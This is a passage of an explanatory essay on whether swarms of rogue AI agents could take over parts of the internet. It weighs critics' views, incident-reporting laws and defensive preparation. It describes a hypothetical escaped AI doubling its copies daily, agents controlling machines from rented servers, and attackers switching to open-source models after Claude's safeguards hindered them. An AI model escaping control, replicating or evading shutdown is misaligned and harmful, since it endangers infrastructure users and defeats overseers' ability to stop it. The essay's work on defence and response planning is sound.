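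Another objection is that AI needs computing power. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little because the malicious program is small and the victims pay for the electricity. A swarm of AI agents has to run large models somewhere. If it uses a company's models, the company can watch what it does and cut it off. If it uses models that anyone can download, it still has to find and pay for the hardware. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

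AI agents need computers that can run a model. This limits how many agents can run at once, but it puts a much looser limit on how many computers they can control. A few thousand agents on rented servers could write small malicious programs and send them to millions of machines, none of which would need to run a model. People could then stop the agents by finding those servers and shutting them down, though the programs already sent out might keep working.

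Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify doubted that anyone could take over the whole internet, but thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean. It could mean infecting most of the world's devices, being able to cut off anyone's connection, or holding a smaller number of machines that nobody else could regain control of. The first two would be unprecedented. The third is closest to Amodei's word "persistent", and the Conficker worm came fairly close to achieving it. Microsoft had released a fix a month before Conficker appeared, yet hundreds of thousands of computers were still infected years later.

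A swarm could do terrible damage without achieving any of these. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster", and said he was more worried that an out-of-control AI might cause an industrial accident. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who is sceptical of the larger claim, thought rogue agents might black out the internet in one region by hacking a power station.

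Taken literally, Amodei's warning looks unlikely to come true between March and September 2027, the period he named, and he gave too little detail for anyone to check his reasoning. The critics' arguments are less convincing against the possibility of a swarm that does many billions of dollars of damage and takes months to remove. Several critics also reasoned from today's models, whereas Amodei was talking about models that nobody had built yet.

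### Finding flaws and fixing them

Sabin reports that in September 2026 researchers at Google and Anthropic described several new cases in which criminals and government-backed hackers used swarms of AI agents to automate their attacks. Anthropic saw some attackers switch to open-source models after Claude's safeguards hindered them. Sabin concludes that AI is making attacks faster, cheaper and more capable, but that defenders already know the tactics well.

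If the tactics are familiar, defenders don't always need to match an attacker's intelligence. Installing updates promptly, requiring a second proof of identity and keeping backups offline are routine measures that work whether or not the attacker is clever. But people directed these attacks, so they don't show how well the same measures would work against a swarm of the most capable agents pursuing their own goals.

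Such measures also protect only the organisations that take them. Boston 25 News reports that a company like Google can strengthen its defences against such attacks, while schools, hospitals and water systems may take years to do the same. An attacker that wanted to cause disruption would presumably start with the organisations slowest to update.

AI helps defenders find flaws before attackers do, but somebody still has to fix them. Suppose AI reports 100 flaws a week to the people who maintain a widely used program, and they can check and release 20 repairs a week. After a year, more than 4,000 flaws would still need repair. Many of them might be of little use to an attacker, but somebody would have to work out which.

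AI can find a flaw and often suggest a repair in minutes, but a maintainer has to check that the repair doesn't break anything, and then every user has to install it. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so the users who wait longest to install it may be in more danger than before.

### Seventy-two hours

Governments can't respond to an incident they haven't heard about, and legislators have begun to require reports. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) says that large developers of advanced AI will have to report critical safety incidents to New York within 72 hours once the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. California already requires reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

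These deadlines are short for legislation, but software can do a great deal in that time. Suppose an escaped AI doubled the number of its copies once a day. It would have 8 times as many after 72 hours and about 33,000 times as many after 15 days. It would probably run out of suitable hardware long before then, as Thickstun argues, but an official who first heard about it on the fifteenth day would still face a larger problem than the one the developer discovered.

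The deadlines apply only to telling the government, so a company can still cut the power at once. A careful company would do both within the hour. Reports matter more when the company can't stop the AI alone or when other organisations need a warning. Both laws require only developers to report, so a cloud company that found somebody else's agent on its servers would not have to.

Neither law gives officials a plan for what to do with a report. Writing a plan during a crisis would be slow, and passing a new law would be slower. Amodei has written that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses. Presidents and ministers can act much faster under emergency powers, but only if those powers cover the machines in question and somebody knows how to switch the machines off.

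### What has to exist beforehand

Most of what the players in RAND's exercise wanted has to be in place before a crisis begins. Installing manual controls in a water system takes years, and talks with Beijing about a rogue AI will go better if the two sides have discussed the subject before. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend work on fast analysis of AI-enabled attacks, backup systems, secure communications and a detailed response plan.

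Amodei's essay focuses on an earlier stage. He wants outside evaluators to have continuing, employee-like access to every leading AI company so that they could notice and report problems. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. He also wants the leading AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He believes that delaying critical levels of capability by even a year or two would greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment.

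In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should give priority to avoiding disaster however AI develops, partly by making its AI systems more resilient. They don't propose slowing AI or winning the race for it. Jackson argues that this approach could also be good for business. A country that adopts AI later but has fewer accidents might gain more in the long run than the first country to adopt it, because damage from accidents offsets some of the benefit. If he is right, governments and companies have a selfish reason to prepare, even if they disagree about the chance of a takeover.

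Stronger defences also help with the problem that paralysed RAND's players, because they work whoever is attacking. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a response to Vermeer and Heitzenrater's optimism, similarly argues that a society able to stop a superintelligence at the moment it tried to do harm would be safe from a misaligned one and also from one that obeyed a criminal, a hostile state or an ambitious company. Aligning the AI would not give the same protection, since an aligned AI might faithfully serve any of those three. Such defences would be hard to build, and nobody has shown that it is possible to build them against a system much more capable than its opponents.

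Preparation also lets people act on weaker evidence. Suppose an official gets a warning about a rogue AI and believes that, if the warning is right, the AI will do $100 billion of damage unless the government shuts down part of the network today. The shutdown would cost $20 billion, because hospitals, banks and shops can't work without their connections. To minimize expected losses, the official should act only if the chance that the warning is right exceeds 20%, the cost of the shutdown divided by the damage it would prevent. If backups cut the cost of the shutdown to $2 billion, the threshold falls to 2%.

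In the first hours of an incident, there will usually be little evidence. A prepared country could act on a modest suspicion, while the AI was still on a few machines, but an unprepared one would have to wait for something closer to proof. The prepared country would also have many more false alarms. If it shut systems down each time there was a 2% chance that the threat was real, 49 out of 50 shutdowns would be unnecessary. People would tolerate that only if shutdowns caused minor disruption, such as a day of using paper forms, and didn't close hospitals.
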